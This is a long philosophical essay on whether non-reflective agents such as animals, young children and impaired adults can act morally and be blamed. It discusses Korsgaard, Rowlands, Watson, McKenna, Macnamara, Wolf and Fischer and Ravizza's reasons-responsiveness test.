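One natural reply to Korsgaard is that an animal's act can be moral because of the emotion behind it, even if the animal never assesses that emotion. Dixon (2008) opposes this reply in *Animals, emotions & morality*, where she examines various arguments that some animals have morally laden emotions and finds them unconvincing.

Hooley reports in *Moral Animals?* that Rowlands takes all emotions to involve evaluation, and morally laden emotions to involve moral evaluation. Fear, for example, evaluates something as dangerous, and compassion might evaluate another's suffering as bad. Someone who thinks moral action requires reflection could reply that a creature evaluates something only if it can ask whether its evaluation is correct. On this view, a non-reflective animal might have a feeling that resembles compassion and leads to the same behaviour, but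 the feeling would not be compassion.

This seems too strict for human emotions. A man who bursts into tears at a stranger's grief is compassionate before he considers whether his tears are appropriate. The defender of reflection can answer that the man could have considered this, and the dog could not. But the defender must then explain how a capacity the man did not use makes his feeling compassion.

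### Rowlands's attack on scrutiny and control

Rowlands looks for such an explanation in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) and concludes that there isn't one. He introduces a character called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin is sad when others suffer and happy when they are happy, and he helps them because of these feelings. But he cannot ask whether his feelings are the right ones or whether he ought to act on them. Rowlands contrasts him with a second character, Marlow, named after Joseph Conrad's narrator. Marlow can examine his motives in light of moral principles.

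Most people will feel some pull towards saying that only Marlow acts morally. Rowlands thinks they are relying on a chain of claims:

- An agent with access to its motives can scrutinise them.
- Scrutiny gives the agent control over them.
- Control makes the motives normative, so that they make a claim on the agent, who can accept or resist it.
- Only normative motives can be moral.

Myshkin fails at the first step, so his compassion merely causes him to act. In a passage that Schrynemakers (2022) quotes in *Animal Morality*, Rowlands compares him to "a bobbing cork on a sea of motivations" and contrasts him with Marlow, who floats above the sea and decides which motives to act on.

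Rowlands attacks the second link, from scrutiny to control. Hooley explains that Rowlands considers three defences of it. The first is that the link is basic and needs no explanation, and the second is that the experience of scrutinising a motive gives the agent control over it. Rowlands rejects both. The third and most plausible is that control comes from metacognition, which here means thinking about one's own motives and the principles that might support them.

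Suppose Marlow is angry with a beggar, asks himself whether his anger is justified, and decides that it is not. His upbringing, his mood or the people around him may have led him to that verdict. Rowlands cites psychological research suggesting that moral judgments vary with circumstances, even trivial ones such as whether a room smells clean. But his main point, that "we can be motivated to evaluate our motivations in one way rather than ...", does not depend on these findings. If Marlow needs a second thought to control his anger, he seems to need a third to control the second, and so on without end. If he can rely on the second thought without a third, it is unclear why Myshkin needs a second thought to control his compassion. Rowlands calls the belief that metacognition escapes this problem the "myth of the meta".

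### How a Kantian might reply

*Fellow Creatures* appeared eight years before Rowlands's book, but it suggests a reply. In another footnote, Korsgaard distinguishes two kinds of inhibition. A dog may leave a piece of meat alone because his fear of his owner is stronger than his hunger, whereas a person can leave it alone because she judges that taking it would be wrong. A Kantian can say that this judgment controls her hunger because she refrains for a reason that she recognises as a reason, not because the judgment is a stronger, higher-level impulse.

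The judgment then does not need a further controller. Korsgaard treats belief and action as parallel, and the point is easier to see with belief. A juror who concludes that a witness lied does not choose her conclusion, and it would be worth much less if she could. It is hers because she reached it by weighing the evidence. Similarly, Marlow's verdict on his anger is his because he weighed the reasons for and against it, even if his weighing has causes.

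The Kantian can also appeal to the two standpoints. Rowlands describes Marlow's reflection from outside, as a series of events. But Marlow cannot treat his verdict this way while trying to reach it, because he would then be waiting to see what he decides instead of deciding. On Korsgaard's view, a causal explanation of his verdict does not compete with his reasons for it, because explaining and deciding are different activities.

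I think this reply stops the regress, but only by replacing the claim that Marlow has a special kind of control with the claim that his verdict responds to reasons. Myshkin's compassion seems to respond to reasons too, since it arises when people suffer and subsides when they recover. The Kantian must therefore insist that a response to reasons can be moral only if the agent recognises them *as reasons*. That is close to what the argument was meant to prove, and Rowlands has no reason to grant it.

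The regress also creates a problem for Rowlands because, as Hooley notes, someone could accept it and conclude that human beings are not moral either. To avoid this, Rowlands bases moral responsibility on understanding instead of control. On his view, Marlow is responsible because he understands what he is doing, whereas Myshkin lacks this understanding and is not responsible. Schrynemakers objects that if causes beyond Marlow's control determine how he assesses his motives, it is hard to see how understanding could make him responsible. Rowlands can reply that responsibility never required control. But then a Kantian can likewise hold that scrutiny makes a motive normative without giving the agent any further control over it.

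Schrynemakers agrees with Rowlands that scrutiny is not enough for control, but thinks that control is possible without scrutiny. She adopts an agent-causal theory of freedom, on which an agent can start an action without prior events making it inevitable. People often seem to choose without being aware of choosing, as when they take a particular path home or adjust the swing of a bat. She suggests that a dog that dragged an injured dog off a busy road was unconsciously choosing between fear and concern. On her account, the rescuing dog could have given up sooner, so it had enough control to act morally, though not enough self-understanding to deserve praise.

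This would give Myshkin control without making him reflective. But the rescue does not show that the dog chose anything, since its concern may have been stronger than its fear. Korsgaard would describe the rescue that way, and the dog would have behaved the same whether or not it chose. Only someone who already accepts agent causation in people has much reason to extend it to dogs.

### The objection from habit

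Another objection to Korsgaard is that people rarely reflect in the way she describes. They thank a bus driver, interrupt a junior colleague or give up a seat without considering whether they should, and others still judge them considerate or rude. If people can be judged morally for what they do without reflection, a lack of reflection cannot be what excludes animals from such judgment.

In *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, Musschenga (2015) takes this objection seriously because he thinks human habits and animal morality work in much the same way. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic mental processes from slow, deliberate ones, and he holds that habitual moral behaviour uses only the automatic kind. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who says that norms absorbed "without the self's permission, approval, or identification" make up much of what people are as agents.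 So if people are responsible for what they do automatically, we need to know why animals are not.

Musschenga's answer uses Bill Pollard's idea of intervention control. People can usually interrupt a habit or decide beforehand not to follow it, which they cannot do with a reflex or with digestion. Pollard thinks this control is enough to make someone responsible for habitual behaviour. In Musschenga's example, John always takes the same route to work because he believes it is the fastest, and sometimes takes it by accident when he is going somewhere else. When he learns of a faster route, he can see that the reason for his habit no longer holds, and change it. Animals can inhibit their habits too, but Musschenga says they cannot do so deliberately, for a reason, because this requires reflection.

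Musschenga illustrates the difference by giving Myshkin a habit of handing money to beggars. One of them, Pjotr, has become rich by begging in various disguises. A reflective person who found this out would eventually stop giving him money. He thinks the unreflective Myshkin would carry on, because the sight of Pjotr begging would still trigger the habit.

The example is less convincing than it looks, because Myshkin could change without reflecting. Korsgaard's puppy stopped approaching beehives because one bad experience changed how it saw them, and it did not need to reflect on its principles. Similarly, if Myshkin saw Pjotr counting his money over a good dinner, he might stop seeing him as someone who suffers, and his compassion might fade without his ever asking whether it was justified. Musschenga needs a case in which the facts look the same to Myshkin but a reflective person would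 see that the habit is wrong. For example, a kind man who always gives more to beggars who remind him of his own children might notice this and find it unfair, which Myshkin could never do.

### Can an unused capacity matter?

Suppose the kind man never notices. He could have questioned his habit, but that ability played no part in any of his gifts. It may seem strange that an unused ability should make his conduct moral when Myshkin's is not.

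A person's capacity to reflect can matter even when she isn't using it, if she would use it when needed. An experienced driver does not deliberate about every turn, but she is still in control, because she would start paying attention if a child ran into the road. In the same way, a person may be in control of a habit that runs smoothly without reflection, but only if she would notice the habit going wrong. A man who has always talked over women, in a family and an office where everyone does it, may never come across anything that makes him stop and think.

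It still seems fair to criticise him, because once someone points out what he is doing, he can understand the complaint and try to change. This capacity explains why others may make demands on him that they could not make on a dog, so it is relevant to his accountability. It is much less clear that it is relevant to whether his behaviour was inconsiderate.

Suppose two elderly sisters have always comforted anyone who cries. One develops dementia and can no longer examine her motives, but when her nurse starts crying, she still takes the nurse's hand out of the same concern as before. Her healthy sister would have done the same without thinking about it. If such an act is morally good only when the person can reflect on her motives, then only the healthy sister's act would be good, even though she would not have reflected either. A Kantian could reply that the first sister's concern still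 expresses principles she endorsed when she was well. But that reply would not work if she had grown up with the habit and never questioned it.

Musschenga accepts Rowlands's claim that some animals are moral subjects and argues that some species follow moral norms, but he denies that animals are responsible for following or breaking them. His appeal to intervention therefore supports only the claim that an animal's conduct can be morally good or bad even though nobody can hold the animal to account for it, which is weaker than Korsgaard's position.

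### Simoneau-Gilbert's objection from children

Simoneau-Gilbert accepts that reflective self-control is real and important to adult moral agency, and that animals lack it. She objects that making it a requirement excludes too many people. She imagines a five-year-old who shows great concern for her classmates. On Korsgaard's theory, the girl's behaviour would be neither moral nor immoral. Her teacher might call her good to encourage her development, but this would not yet be true.

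Simoneau-Gilbert thinks Korsgaard has three options. First, she could count young children as moral agents, but then she would have to give up the requirement of reflective self-government. Second, she could count only older children and adults. She would then have to explain why adults are more competent moral agents than ten-year-olds, and would probably have to admit that reflective self-control comes in degrees. Simoneau-Gilbert concedes that Korsgaard could accept this and say that moral agency begins at a certain point on the scale. Third, she could raise the standard and count only adults, on the grounds that children lack a stable and authoritative view of their own motives. But there is evidence that children have a stable conception of themselves from about age eight, and that by the end of primary school they can weigh several moral principles and act on the result. It would also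 be hard to say when in adulthood moral agency begins.

The difficulty of drawing a line is the weaker part of this objection. Some children can read and others cannot, even though there is no exact moment when a child becomes able to read. The case of the five-year-old is a more serious problem, because her concern for her classmates seems good in itself and not just as practice for later.

Korsgaard says that infants are rational beings whose reason has not yet developed, although she does not defend this claim in the lecture. The claim might explain why an infant has the moral standing of a person, but it does not show that a five-year-old has adopted the principle behind her kindness. The kind man has a capacity that he fails to use, whereas the girl may not have it yet.

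Simoneau-Gilbert also cites research by Marjorie Rhodes and Lisa Chalik, who found that children between three and nine tend to see harming members of other groups as more like breaking a convention than breaking a universal moral rule. She takes this as evidence that young children do not grasp that moral norms apply to everyone, as Kant's test requires. But a child might be able to step back from her anger, ask whether she should act on it, and answer by a standard that protects only her own group. Many adults have done this, including people who thought carefully about whether to own slaves and decided that they could. If we could not morally evaluate the conduct of people who fail to see that moral norms protect everyone, these adults would be excused too. Korsgaard would presumably say that the slave owners were able to see that moral norms protect everyone but did not. She would then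 need evidence about what the children are able to see, not just about how they usually answer.

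## The argument that blame is a demand its target must understand

Another argument for exempting non-reflective agents is about the act of blaming, whereas Korsgaard's is about what an agent must be able to do in its own mind. If blaming someone means making a demand of them, it may make sense only when they can understand the demand. The argument implies that there is something senseless about holding a dog accountable for a bite, but it leaves open whether the bite is morally bad.

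### Watson's argument

The argument comes from Watson's 1987 essay and goes as follows:

1. Resentment and indignation express a demand for reasonable regard.
2. A demand has an addressee, and it makes sense only if the addressee can understand it.
3. The demand for regard is a moral demand, so understanding it takes moral understanding.
4. Therefore, resentment and indignation make little sense when their target has little moral understanding.

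Watson recognizes that people often keep their resentment to themselves. But he calls the reactive attitudes "incipiently forms of communication" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning that the most direct way to express resentment is to complain to the person one resents.

The third step explains why children are only partly exempt from blame. As Watson describes it, a very young child has no clear idea that other people are real. Later he may know what it is to hurt someone's body but not their feelings. Even when he knows both, he may not grasp how much regard others can reasonably expect, or what would justify giving them less. The four-year-old who bites is partway through this development.

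When Watson says that blaming such a child loses its "point", he means that resentment fails as a demand. An order fails in the same way if the soldier does not speak the language, even if the shouting gets him to move. Watson accepts that scolding a four-year-old often does good. Obedience also does not prove understanding, since most children do roughly what adults demand long before they fully understand why.

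Watson tentatively extends the account to people under great strain. Someone who is rude in the middle of a divorce still understands the demand for regard, but in calmer times she would reject her rudeness as firmly as her victim does. There is less point in resenting her because she already agrees with the complaint.

Watson's argument requires one of the four capacities, recognising a reason. The target of blame has to grasp that another person's complaint counts against what she did. A dog can tell that its owner is displeased and can growl to make its own wishes known, but it may not understand that anyone is entitled to complain.

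### Later versions and the capacities they need

R. Jay Wallace's version is the most demanding. He thinks holding people responsible is part of relationships in which people exchange criticism and justification, so it is reasonable to hold someone accountable only if she is at least a candidate for that exchange. This seems too strict if it excludes an adult who can neither speak nor write but follows every word of a complaint and is ashamed. Wallace could call her a candidate because she would answer if she had the means. He also has an argument from fairness.

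Stephen Darwall, in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), focuses on the authority behind a demand. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, describes a mother who demands that her children clean their rooms. If their grandmother cleans the rooms instead, the children have not met the demand. Darwall would add that a child who cleans his room only because he fears losing his pocket money has also missed part of the demand, since he was supposed to do it because his mother has the standing to ask. On Darwall's account, then, the target of blame must recognise reasons that come from another person's authority. She probably also needs some ability to assess her own motives, because she has to ask whether she should still do what she wants, given the other person's objection.

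Shoemaker's early version of the argument, from 2007, gives feeling a larger role. He thinks blame is also an invitation to feel what the victim feels, so its target needs empathy. On this view, understanding the demand includes responding to a reason.

McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation. Suppose a man makes a joke at a colleague's expense. The joke is his "moral contribution". She tells him it was cruel, which is "moral address". He then apologises, or explains that he had no idea the subject was painful, which is his "moral account". The last stage requires him to exchange justifications. McKenna thinks a badly impaired agent could not manage even the first stage. On his view, an agent has to know how others will interpret her actions, much as a speaker has to know roughly how others will take her words. Without this knowledge, her conduct cannot express the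 good or ill will that people assess when they hold someone responsible.

That last claim is hard to believe of the four-year-old, who can bite out of spite without any idea of how others interpret bites. Watson himself later allowed, in a 2011 paper, that a badly impaired agent can do the kind of wrong that blame responds to, even if nobody can hold them accountable for it.

Macnamara doubts that blame is a demand. Praise is even less like one, since parents who praise their son for sharing his lunch are not demanding that he share it. She suggests that praising or blaming someone means recognising the moral significance of what they did and calling on them to recognise it too. A wrongdoer recognises it by feeling guilty, and usually by apologising and making amends. Her version therefore requires a wrongdoer to recognise a reason and be moved by it, but not to defend himself in argument.

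Robert H. Wallace (not the R. Jay Wallace who wrote about exchanging criticism and justification) relaxes this requirement in *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil* (2019). He thinks the target of blame only needs to know that guilt is the appropriate response, and need not feel it. Russell's Jack knows the moral norms and exactly when a person ought to feel guilty, but feels nothing when someone violates those norms. He would be open to blame on Robert Wallace's version but not on Macnamara's, so saying that the target must "understand" blame does not settle whether someone like Jack is responsible.

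### Russell's condition of moral sense

Russell agrees that responsibility requires feeling, but he thinks the ability to feel guilty is not enough. In his view, a responsible agent must be able to hold both herself and others responsible. Because he thinks holding people responsible involves the reactive attitudes, he requires that she be able to feel and understand them. He calls this the condition of moral sense.

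Russell's main target is R. Jay Wallace, who requires responsible agents to have rational self-control but not moral emotions. Wallace's theory therefore allows for people whom everyone else may hold responsible but who cannot hold anyone responsible themselves. Russell finds this asymmetry puzzling, but it is not an objection by itself, because a person can be a suitable recipient of something they cannot do themselves, such as surgery.

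Russell's better argument is that moral emotions are part of how people grasp moral considerations. Jack can want to avoid punishment and other people's anger because they make his life harder, but these motives are external to morality. A normal person who accepts that she deserves someone's anger is troubled by it because she endorses the norm she broke. Russell describes moral sense as a "feedback-loop" that makes her appreciate how much the norm matters. He adds that children learn moral norms and reactive attitudes together, so Jack must have learned the norms in a quite different way.

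Ishtiyaque Haji disagrees, because he thinks someone could be unable to hold anyone responsible without being less free, less aware of what she is doing or less the author of her own motives. Russell makes it plausible that a person with no moral emotions would have a shallow grasp of morality, but he does not show that the emotions have to be blaming ones. A woman might never resent anybody or feel guilty, yet be unable to bear seeing others suffer and change her behaviour as soon as she learns that it hurts someone. Through compassion she would recognise which considerations matter, much as Russell thinks people do through guilt. Russell might say that she sees other people's pain as terrible but not as something she has to answer for. If so, she lacks something relevant to accountability, but her grasp of what is wrong with hurting people seems as deep as anyone's.

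### Robert Harris and the paradox of extreme evil

On 5 July 1978, Robert Harris and his brother Daniel, who wanted a car for a bank robbery in San Diego, kidnapped two sixteen-year-olds, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, as they ate lunch in a car park. Harris promised to let them go unharmed. He then shot Mayeski in the back as he walked away and chased Baker into the bushes. Agule's *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, drawing on court opinions and press reports, recounts that Harris told Baker to "quit crying, and die like a man" before killing him. Afterwards Harris laughed, ate one of the boys' hamburgers and suggested that he and Daniel pose as police officers and break the news to the parents. Some of his fellow prisoners on death row planned a party for the day of his execution.

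Strawson says that to blame someone is to see him as a member of the moral community, and the philosopher Lawrence Stern described the reactive attitudes as invitations to dialogue. Stern thought that when we disapprove of someone, we normally believe that he shares our principles or could come to share them. Few people could believe this of Harris, even though he looks like a perfect candidate for blame. If blame requires a possible partner in dialogue, Harris is exempt because he is so evil, while someone a little less vicious would still be open to blame.

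Watson avoids this result by observing that "not all communication is dialogue". Harris's refusal to talk expresses his rejection of the moral community. Unlike a small child, Harris understands the demand for regard, and he despises it. Watson concludes that blame requires neither membership of the moral community nor the prospect of dialogue. Blaming someone like Harris then means denouncing him without expecting an adequate reply.

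In *The limits of evil and the role of moral address*, McKenna argues that Strawson's followers never had to treat extreme evil as an excuse in itself. As Robert Wallace explains the argument, they should ask only whether a person *could* take part in the moral community. Harris could, because he had to understand its values to mock and repudiate them. He finds the joke about telling the parents funny only because he knows what the news would do to them. Agule also thinks that Harris's taunts and attempts to avoid capture show that he knew others would see his acts as deeply wrong.

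This evidence shows that Harris understood morality at least as well as Jack does. It is unclear whether it shows more, since a person can know that others will be horrified without seeing why they should be. If understanding blame requires the ability to feel guilty, McKenna needs evidence that Harris could feel guilty, and the record on this is poor. Agule reports that a psychiatrist at Harris's sentencing diagnosed antisocial personality disorder, and that doctors in later litigation offered evidence of brain damage and fetal alcohol syndrome. But one of Harris's sisters remembered him as the most sensitive of the children, who cried and cried when Bambi's mother died.

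Suppose Harris really could not feel guilty, and this exempts him from blame. Many people would hate that conclusion, but it would not be a paradox, because he would be exempt for lacking a capacity. An equally cruel man who had it would still be to blame.

Robert Wallace thinks McKenna's reply is incomplete, because people may reasonably give up addressing Harris and still think he is blameworthy. He compares Harris to a boy who keeps cheating at baseball and does not care when the other children call him out. Eventually they stop penalising him and just don't let him play, though they have not decided that he cannot understand the rules. Wallace describes well what people do with someone like Harris, but this is a weak objection to McKenna, who says that Harris is a possible target of moral demands, not that anyone has to keep making them.

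Harris's childhood raises a different problem. His father beat him and threatened to shoot him, his mother pushed him away when he tried to touch her, and other inmates raped him in youth detention. People who learn this usually feel less sure about blaming him. But it does not change what he understood when he pulled the trigger, so Watson's argument about demands cannot explain their hesitation. Watson suggests that they come to see Harris as a victim as well as a murderer, and suspect they might have turned out the same way. Agule thinks blame and sympathy are both fitting here, even though they conflict. If that is right, feeling torn about Harris is not evidence that he was less responsible.

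### Private blame and blame for the dead

A person can resent a colleague for years without telling anyone. T. M. Scanlon therefore denies that blame is communication, or even the beginning of it. He grants that expressing blame may be pointless if its target cannot appreciate it, but he does not think this makes the blame itself inappropriate.

Macnamara replies that Scanlon confuses a message with the act of sending it. A "No Trespassing" sign is a message even while it is in the owner's garage, because it has content and the function of getting others to take up that content. Macnamara borrows a theory from the philosophy of biology, on which a thing's function is an effect of earlier things of its kind that helps explain why such things still exist. Pumping blood is a function of hearts because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping it. Macnamara thinks that resentment has similarly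 led wrongdoers to feel guilty and make amends, which has held communities together. People who grow up in these communities learn to care about morality, and so they feel resentment too. She admits there is no direct experimental evidence that resentful faces produce guilt, and relies partly on everyday experience.

If this is right, private resentment can be a message. But a message might still be appropriate when its target cannot understand it. Fear presumably exists because it helped animals escape danger, yet it is still fitting for a man trapped in a burning building, because the fire is dangerous. Resentment might likewise be fitting whenever someone has shown ill will, whatever the function of resentment is.

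People also blame the dead, who cannot feel guilty or apologise. Botting, in *A dialectical model of moral address*, reports that McKenna treats blaming someone who is present as the central case and counts other cases as blame to the extent that they resemble it. Macnamara answers that blame is backward-looking as well as forward-looking. It represents someone as having shown ill will, which can be true of a dead person who could understand moral demands when alive.

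Macnamara's reply is sensible, but it changes the question from whether the target can understand the blame to whether she could understand morality when she acted. The second question does seem to be the one that matters. If a man bites someone out of malice and then has a stroke that destroys his moral understanding, his victim can still reasonably resent the bite. If a two-year-old bites someone and grows up to be a thoughtful adult, he could understand a complaint perfectly at thirty, but it would be absurd to resent him for it. The idea that blame is a message does not explain this, because the thirty-year-old can receive the message and the man who had the stroke cannot. McKenna could explain it by saying that the two-year-old could not show the relevant kind of ill will. But then the child is exempt because of what his bite could express, whether or not blame is communication.

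### Deserved blame that changes nothing

Talbert objects that blame can be appropriate even when it has no chance of moving the person blamed. He imagines prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp condemning their murderers. He argues that their condemnation still has a point if the executioners are too hardened to be moved by it, and that it would be strange if its appropriateness depended on the remote possibility of a last-minute conversion.

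Watson replied in his 2011 paper that people who will not listen differ greatly from people who cannot. Nazis and mafiosi occasionally return to morality because they still care about some people and some values. He thinks psychopaths have no such concern to return to. Macnamara finds this reply unsatisfying on its own because it does not explain why the difference should matter if both kinds of people will ignore the blame anyway.

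Macnamara answers with an example from J. L. Austin, the philosopher of language, about promising a donkey a carrot. The speaker misuses the practice of promising because a donkey cannot be the recipient of a promise, not because the promise will fail to please it. She thinks blaming someone who cannot feel guilty is a misuse of the same kind. The camp guards can feel guilty, even if they never will, so it makes sense to blame them.

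This answers the charge that the argument confuses appropriate blame with effective blame, but it does not show that blame resembles a promise in the relevant way. A promise gives its recipient a claim on the speaker, and a donkey cannot hold or waive such a claim. But suppose one of the guards really was incapable of guilt. He still starved and beat the prisoners because he thought their lives were worthless, and it is hard to see what their resentment would lack. Macnamara acknowledges that a full defence of her argument needs a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role. Without one, her opponents can say that the guard made himself eligible for blame by treating people with contempt.

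### Blame as protest

If blame does not have to reach the wrongdoer, it either has some other purpose or has none. Hieronymi suggested in 2001 that resentment is a protest. When someone wrongs you and nobody disowns what he did, his act stands as a claim that people may treat you that way, and in resenting him you reject the claim. Smith similarly thinks blame protests against a false claim about someone's moral status. The person blaming seeks acknowledgment from the wrongdoer, the rest of the moral community, or both. When people today blame the slaveholders of the American South, for example, they want the community to go on acknowledging the wrong. Talbert goes further and thinks a victim can protest simply to affirm her own worth, whether or not anyone replies.

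Against Talbert, Macnamara says that people can choose a purpose for what they say but not for an emotion such as resentment. Even when someone uses a thing for her own purpose, its function stays the same, just as a stapler holding a door open is still for fastening paper. Against Smith, she argues that the desires built into emotions do not usually vary with the audience. A frightened man wants to run even when running would be stupid, so a resentful woman probably wants the wrongdoer's acknowledgment even when she knows she will not get it. Macnamara compares blame to an open letter, which is for the public to read but is still addressed to someone.

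The last point seems true of much resentment. Victims often say that they want the person who hurt them to admit it, and that sympathy from others is no substitute. But this shows only what they want. People also want apologies from those who will never be able to give them, and wanting one does not make their resentment a mistake.

A better reply is that protest has conditions too. A woman who loses her house in a flood may be furious, but she has nothing to protest against, because a flood expresses no view of her worth. The same is true of a frightened dog that bites her. Protest therefore requires a wrongdoer whose act implies that the victim does not matter. This requirement is weaker than Watson's, since a person might hold others in contempt without being able to understand their objections. Protest theories would exempt most animals, but perhaps not Harris, even on the most pessimistic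 view of what he could feel.

### Responsibility without a moral community

On all the conversational theories, responsibility holds between people. Michael Zimmerman rejects this in *Moral Responsibility and the Moral Community* (2016), where he distinguishes several claims that responsibility depends on a community and argues that none is both true and important. In an earlier book, *An Essay on Moral Responsibility* (1988), he compared judging that someone is to blame to finding a debit in the ledger of her life. The debit can be there whether or not anyone looks. If the last person on earth set fire to a forest for fun, knowing that the animals in it would burn, nobody would be left to resent her or hear her excuses, but she would still seem blameworthy.

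Botting objects to the ledger view on the grounds that ordinary blame does more than record a fact. It can harm the person blamed, so it needs a stronger justification than a true report does. That is a fair point about blaming people, but Zimmerman's claim is about being to blame, and the last person on earth can be to blame without anyone blaming her.

Conversational theorists can reply that their view requires only the capacity to take part in a community, not an actual community. The last person on earth grew up among others and would understand a complaint if anyone were there to make it. She can also reproach herself, although Watson admits that self-blame is awkward for his account, because people normally make demands of someone else.

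This is the best reply to Zimmerman, but it needs an explanation of why the capacity for conversation matters when there is nobody to talk to. The obvious explanation is that someone with this capacity can see what is wrong with burning animals alive. In that case, she is responsible because she could recognise the reason against the fire. Her ability to discuss that reason with others would be good evidence that she could recognise it, but she might have recognised it without being able to discuss it.

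## The argument that it is unfair to blame those who cannot recognise moral reasons

If the last person on earth is to blame for the fire because she could recognise the reason against it, something has to explain why that ability matters. One explanation is that it would be unfair to blame anyone who lacked it. Brink and Nelkin (2024) give the example of a small child who does not break up a fight. An adult who stood by might deserve blame, but blaming the child seems unfair. The argument behind this thought runs as follows:

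1. Holding someone accountable for breaking a moral requirement burdens them with resentment, reproach or something worse.
2. It is unfair to burden someone for breaking a requirement if they could not recognise the reasons behind it or could not act on those reasons.
3. Therefore, it is fair to hold someone accountable only if they have moral competence, which is the ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them.

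This argument concedes more than Korsgaard's does, since it allows that the four-year-old bit out of spite and that the bite was wrong. In *What Is an Excuse?*, Kelly explains how an act can be wrong when its agent is not to blame. Someone who makes groundless accusations during an attack of paranoia wrongs the people she accuses, even if nobody could reasonably expect her to hold back. Kelly thinks moral principles must be general to guide large numbers of people, so they mostly ignore differences in what individuals can manage. Those differences instead affect how much we should blame someone.

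### JoJo's incompetence

JoJo first appeared in Wolf's "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987). His father, the dictator of a small, undeveloped country, dotes on him and takes him along on his daily routine. As an adult, JoJo sends people to prison, to torture chambers or to their deaths on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does. On a real self view, he is fully responsible. Wolf finds this dubious because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

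Wolf points out that nobody controls the upbringing that gave them their values, and most people are responsible anyway. So JoJo's lack of control over his upbringing does not by itself excuse him. JoJo differs from most people because his upbringing left him unable to see that torture is wrong. Wolf calls the ability he lacks "sanity", adapting a legal test on which a sane person knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

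Suppose JoJo has a brother with the same childhood who can see that torture is monstrous, but orders it because he enjoys the power. Wolf's reason for excusing JoJo does not apply to the brother, but it would apply to a man from a loving family who lost all sense of right and wrong through a brain disease. *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History* (Agule, 2017) defends the general principle that responsibility depends on the capacities an agent has when he acts. A terrible childhood may explain why someone lacks those capacities, and may be good evidence that he does, but it is not an excuse in itself.

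Wolf extends her diagnosis to Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists, who she thinks were not fully responsible if their societies left them unable to see their mistakes. Many readers will resist this, partly because failing to see a mistake is different from being unable to see it. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, think Wolf overlooks this difference in JoJo's case. JoJo does not know that torture is wrong, but he might have been able to find out.

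Faraci and Shoemaker also tested whether people share Wolf's intuition, by asking students at Bowling Green State University to rate JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Thirty students read about a cruel dictator whose childhood the story did not mention, and their average rating was 5.8. Another thirty read Wolf's story, with the added detail that the country was entirely cut off from the outside world. Their average was 4.77, and none of them gave him a 1. A third group of thirty read a version in which JoJo spends a year abroad at 21 and learns that other leaders treat their subjects with respect, but goes home and tortures people anyway. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected this group to blame him more than the second group did, but its average of 4.93 was not significantly different.

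These results suggest that a bad childhood reduces blame somewhat, and that few people find JoJo's innocence obvious. They are weaker evidence against Wolf's principle, because none of the stories said that JoJo *could not* learn that torture is wrong. A student who assumed JoJo had never bothered to think about it would blame him, and Wolf could agree with her.

### What would make the blame unfair

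R. Jay Wallace links blame to fairness most explicitly in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He thinks resentment and indignation find their "natural expression" in sanctions, from avoidance and scolding to punishment. Holding people responsible therefore exposes them to harm, so it must be fair. Hieronymi (2004), in *The Force and Fairness of Blame*, quotes his conclusion that it is unreasonable to make moral demands of people who "lack the general power to grasp and comply with the reasons" that support those demands. Because the power is general, a man who hits someone in a temper still has it, even though he failed to use it.

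Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, draw on the criminal law to argue that blame and punishment are fair only if the agent had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. Such an opportunity requires the cognitive capacity to tell right from wrong and the volitional capacity to act accordingly. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, seems to have kept the cognitive capacity but partly lost the volitional one after an explosion drove an iron bar through his skull. He had great difficulty doing what he judged he should do.

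A fair opportunity also depends on the circumstances. If a gunman forces a woman to bite a stranger, she may know that biting is wrong and have excellent self-control, but she still has an excuse. Brink and Nelkin can therefore treat Strawson's excuses and exemptions as the same kind of thing. A child's immaturity is like an excuse that lasts for years and covers most of what he does.

Brink and Nelkin also say that a competent agent must be able to step back from her desires and evaluate them, which they think small children and animals cannot do. Fairness may not require this. If the four-year-old can see that biting hurts and can stop for that reason, he has an opportunity not to bite, even if he cannot ask himself whether his anger is justified. Brink and Nelkin might reply that he will stop only when his sympathy happens to be stronger than his anger. But that is a doubt about how reliable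 his control is, and we can settle it by looking at how he behaves in different situations.

Private resentment is a difficulty for Wallace's view because it may never lead to a sanction. Gideon Rosen avoids this difficulty by appealing to the thoughts that resentment contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks resentment is appropriate only if these thoughts are true. One is that the person acted with "an objectionable pattern of concern", and another is that she deserves to suffer for it. Rosen holds that it would be unfair to sanction someone who could not recognise and respond to the reasons against her act. The thought that such a person deserves to suffer is therefore false, and resenting her is inappropriate even if she never learns of it.

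Rosen's view depends on the contested theory that an emotion is fitting when it represents its object accurately. Pál-Wallin (2025) rejects this theory in *In opposition to alethic views of moral responsibility*. Rosen's view also depends on the claim that resentment contains the thought that someone deserves to suffer, which many of Rosen's opponents deny.

### Fischer and Ravizza's test

Applying any of these accounts requires knowing whether someone could have recognised and acted on a reason that she ignored. The best-known test, from Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998), applies to the mechanism, or process, that actually led to the act rather than to the agent as a whole.

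They focus on mechanisms because of a kind of example devised by Harry Frankfurt. Suppose a man decides to bite someone. Unknown to him, a scientist has wired up his brain and would have made him bite if he had wavered, but he doesn't waver, and the scientist does nothing. The man would have bitten whatever reasons he had against it, yet he seems responsible, because he did it on his own. Fischer and Ravizza therefore set the scientist aside and ask how the man's ordinary deliberation would have responded to different reasons. The test has four steps:

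1. Identify the mechanism that produced the act, and hold it fixed.
2. Imagine a range of situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do something else.
3. Check which of these reasons the agent would recognise. This is receptivity. The reasons must form an intelligible pattern and include some moral ones.
4. Check whether the agent would act on a sufficient reason in at least one of these situations. This is reactivity.

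The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which for Fischer and Ravizza depends partly on its history.

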